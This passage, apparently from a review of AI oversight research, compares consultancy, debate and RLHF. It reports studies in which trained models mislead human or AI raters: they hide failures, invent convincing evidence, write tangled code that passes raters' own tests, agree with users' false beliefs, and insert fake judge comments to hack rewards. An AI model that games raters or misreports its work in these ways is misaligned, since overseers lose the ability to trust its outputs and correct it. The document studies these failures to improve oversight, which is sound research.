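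The measure is also closer to the accuracy figures from assigned consultancy than the criticism suggests. When half the consultants are assigned the correct answer, accuracy, like the new measure, depends only on how much more readily the judge agrees with correct consultants than with incorrect ones, so OpenTrust would score 50%. The criticism applies more strongly to accuracy in open consultancy, where a high figure may only mean that the adviser was reliable. The new measure has the advantage of putting unassisted judging on the same scale as the other protocols, even when the judge can't see the advocates' source text.

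The results come from one judge and one kind of easy problem. They also rest on the assumption that a model told to lie behaves like one that has learned to lie for its own reasons. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures, and suggest also examining the questions on which a protocol rewards honesty least.

### People who know that the adviser is usually right

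The two experiments in *Confirmation bias* tested open consultancy with human judges. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about them. Each question had two possible answers. The adviser's own answer was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who always accepted it would have scored 75%.

This choice of subjects was deliberate. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed 399 of those conversations about general-knowledge questions. Conversations that ended with the right answer averaged 4.5 turns, and those that ended with the wrong one averaged 5.6. Harder questions may simply take longer to discuss, but the difference could also mean that participants answered the questions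 they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If so, the benefit of combining people with a model would shrink as models learned what people know.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, asked GPT-3.5 about them and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have been right significantly more often if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

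The published figures show that participants lost accuracy by rejecting right answers from the model. Each participant saw one question that the model had answered wrongly, and in 72 of these 192 cases the participant ended up with the right answer. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, participants must also have rejected about 100 of the model's right answers. They were better than chance at telling when to overrule the model, but they saw three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so they rejected more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

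In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation, so these were not really successes of oversight. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions may not work against a model that lies consistently.

Reading arguments for both answers made people less inclined to follow the model. The odds they gave its answer typically rose about threefold, compared with fivefold among people who had not read the arguments. Those who read the arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, which is similar to what Kenton and colleagues found in open debate. But the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which was not a statistically significant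 difference.

The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. The instructions said that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time." GPT-4 also wrote a list of questions to help half the participants check its answer.

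The lists did not help. Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time, and those without them were right 74% of the time (*p* = 0.19). In the first wave of the experiment, the lists were associated with slightly lower accuracy. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. A separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, was also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers.

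Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. One participant who accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Failing to find an objection is weak evidence that an answer is right when the person searching doesn't know what to look for. Experts reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggested lines of research likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

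In the version of *Confirmation bias* presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, the researchers wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy. They had not tested multi-round debate themselves. Elasky and colleagues have since found, using models as judges, that a critic can improve on a proposer who defends its own solution, provided the critic is better than the judge at finding errors.

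## Training on human approval as a form of consultancy

What an AI adviser says depends partly on what its developers rewarded during training. Many AI models have been trained with RLHF, which rewards answers that people approve of. This training closely resembles consultancy.

### The model as consultant, the rater as judge

RLHF usually has four steps:

1. The model writes responses to many prompts.
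2. Human raters score the responses, or say which of two they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings.
4. Developers train the original model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

When a model is trained on human approval, the model is the consultant and the rater is the judge. The model is rewarded when the rater agrees with its response, and no one is rewarded for pointing out the response's faults.

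Developers want correct answers, but what they reward is approval. Suppose the model is right a fraction *q* of the time, and raters approve a share *c* of its correct answers and a share *d* of its incorrect ones. Then

approval = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*

If *q* is 50%, *c* is 70% and *d* is 50%, the approval rate is 60%. The model could raise this to 62% by answering ten more questions in every hundred correctly, or by making its wrong answers convincing enough to raise *d* to 54%, which may be much easier. The increase in approval from greater accuracy is proportional to *c* − *d*. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, greater accuracy doesn't increase approval, but a more convincing style still does.

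Training on human approval favours false answers when raters prefer something that is more common in them, such as agreement with the raters' own beliefs. It can also favour them when the model can't work out the truth but can still improve its presentation. Raters' inability to tell true answers from false ones doesn't by itself push a model towards falsehood.

Sometimes raters can't tell how well a model did because they see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. A rater who sees no message, and thinks there is a 75% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 25% chance that it hid a failure, gives a score of −0.25. Hiding the failure therefore raises the score from −1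 to −0.25, although the installation failed either way.

Lang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RLHF in such cases favours whatever behaviour looks best to the rater. If that behaviour isn't the best available, the model makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices some real performance to make a good impression, or does both. A rater who knew exactly how the model behaved could allow for the hidden messages, but real raters don't know this.

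### Where the likeness fails

Most of the differences between RLHF and consultancy make RLHF safer. Nobody assigns the model a false answer to defend, so the model is closer to an open consultant. When raters can usually recognise a correct answer, being right is often the easiest way to win their approval.

The 2026 training experiments by Kenton and colleagues show how strong this effect can be. The researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems but rewarded it for convincing a judge that its answers were right. At first the model gave wrong answers as instructed, and sometimes revealed the instruction. With training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar with and without the instruction, whether or not a critic took part. Consultants in the earlier experiments could not switch to the correct answer.

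Many tasks are easy to check. A program can test code or compare an answer with a key, so developers don't need to rely on approval. Elasky and colleagues contrast these tasks with creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where training still depends heavily on ratings by people or models.

Another difference is that the reward comes from a model of the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether a response is correct, whether people approve of it and whether the reward model scores it highly. It mentions a summarising system that learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries, which any reader would notice. A trick that works on both the reward model and people is more dangerous, because developers who read a sample of responses may think the model has improved.

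Michael and colleagues call consultancy a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. This fairly describes how often the adviser argues for a falsehood, but RLHF could do more harm than consultancy experiments show. Judges in those experiments knew that the consultant was wrong half the time, and raters usually get no such warning. The AI consultants were only prompted to persuade the judge, whereas RLHF can train a model directly to exploit its raters' weaknesses.

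### Why comparing two outputs isn't a debate

RLHF raters often choose between two responses to the same prompt. The responses compete for one judge's approval, as in a debate, but both usually come from the same model, and neither is written to expose the other's faults.

Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, although it isn't. If one response corrects the user and the other invents an explanation, the rater can reward the correction. If both invent an explanation, the rater can only choose the better one, and training teaches the model to explain a falsehood more convincingly. A debater arguing against either explanation would gain by pointing out that the wall isn't visible from the Moon.

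Like RLHF, the ensembled consultancy tested by Arnesen and colleagues compares two outputs of one model, but it guarantees that exactly one output argues for the correct answer, which RLHF does not. Comparison without criticism also did not protect the judge in the mathematics experiments.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this problem for responses that agree with a user's false belief. It shows that the reward model can learn to favour agreement over correction, or the reverse, only from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Comparing two responses that share the error gives no information about whether agreement or correction is better.

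In the mixed comparisons, both the strength and the direction of the raters' preferences matter. Under a standard model of how people choose, the reward model's average preference follows the average log-odds of the raters' choices. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in three comparisons and 10% of the time in a fourth. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the first three and −2.20 for the last, so the average is about −0.25. The reward therefore favours correction, although most raters preferred agreement in three of the four comparisons.

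Training then magnifies whichever preference the reward model has learned. In an idealised version of RLHF, each response's new probability is proportional to

original probability × e^(*β* × reward)

where *β* measures how hard developers optimise. Suppose the model originally agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, agreement earns one unit more than correction, and *β* is 2. The odds of agreement rise from 1 to 4 to about 1.85 to 1, so the model now agrees 65% of the time.

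To see how common such preferences are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, which were the majority. Even so, a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' errors more often overall than the version before RLHF.

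### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether RLHF raises approval without raising correctness. In one task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. They trained it with either of two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts from the study by Khan and colleagues, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

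The other task was programming, with another small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B. In a pilot, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average.

The raters then assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

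| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on story arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second row, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model was trained, which is worse than random guessing. They weren't making less effort, since they used the full three minutes for the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

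The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, picked out favourable passages and kept its arguments consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

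These raters approved wrong story answers more than 40% of the time, the rate at which judges in the study by Michael and colleagues believed dishonest human consultants. The tasks differed too much for a close comparison, but the gap is another reason not to treat consultancy as an upper limit.

### What the follow-up found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems in the story experiments that left the model being trained little chance of learning to be right. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The software also cut off the stories so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained.

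Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They found no sign of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward without doing the intended task better.

They blame the reward hacking in the original experiment on the missing text, but their results make that cause less certain. When they removed the full stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference. The follow-up also covered only one of the three cases and used no human raters. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs,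 which may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since the judges in earlier debate experiments couldn't read the stories either. But those judges had verified quotes, and in debates they also heard from an opposing debater. Wen and colleagues' reward model had neither. Their experiment is a good demonstration of what a model can learn from approval when it can't find the truth and its judge can't check it. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF creates those conditions. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real.

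Later studies rewarded persuasion itself, so they are closer to assigned consultancy than to ordinary RLHF. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), using a reward model for persuasiveness made chat models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning substantially increased fabrication and other misaligned behaviour when the reward depended only on changing people's beliefs. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting model and a reward that took honesty and similar qualities into account made the models both better behaved and more persuasive. Persuasion training therefore doesn't have to produce dishonesty.

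### Adding an opponent during training

Those remedies change the reward or the model. Debate instead gives the judge an opponent's criticism while training is under way. Kenton and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge takes the place of human raters. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The researchers compared three rewards:

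- In the RLAIF baseline, the judge read the solution and decided whether the final answer was correct.
- In debate, the judge also read a critique. If the solver earned a reward of *r*, the critic earned 1 − *r*.
- In the third version, a program compared the final answer with an answer key.

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model served as both solver and critic, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and *r* was the share of votes in the solver's favour. On its own, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

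Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate gained only 2.1 percentage points over the baseline, about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key.

Debate helped more after accuracy peaked. With further training, the baseline solver earned more reward while its accuracy fell, but accuracy in debate held up. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't rely on stopping training at that point.

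The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If *w* = *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d* is the overall approval rate, the coefficient equals

(*c* − *d*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / (*w*(1 − *w*)))

Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge approves 90% of those and 30% of the rest. The overall approval rate is 72% and the coefficient is 0.61. If the solver then learns to win approval for 95% of its correct solutions and 70% of its wrong ones, the approval rate rises to 87.5% while the coefficient falls to 0.35. In the real baseline, reward also rose while verdicts became less reliable. In debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

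The baseline solver's main trick was to add comments to its solutions that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The trick was crude, and a human rater would probably have noticed it, so the experiment is better evidence about AI judges than about people.

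Such tricks can also carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gains from learning from the answer key carried over much less well, while the gains from learning to please the judge shrank less. They suggest this is because a judge may make the same error on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

The debate solver did not develop the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out real gaps in solutions, but also to quibble over ambiguous wording. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lowered its reward.

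Earlier experiments that only prompted models to debate could not show any of this. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, for example, the solver didn't learn from the verdicts, so it could not search for the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe Kenton and colleagues' result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with a standard RLAIF baseline.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The results come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run for the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each debate batch trained the solver. Slower learning may have delayed reward hacking,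 although it wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak.

Debate also needed a word limit to work. Without one, critics wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. This fits the "back-stab" that critics learned in the experiments by Wells and colleagues.

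A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may still struggle to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from or because the judge rarely changed its first opinion.
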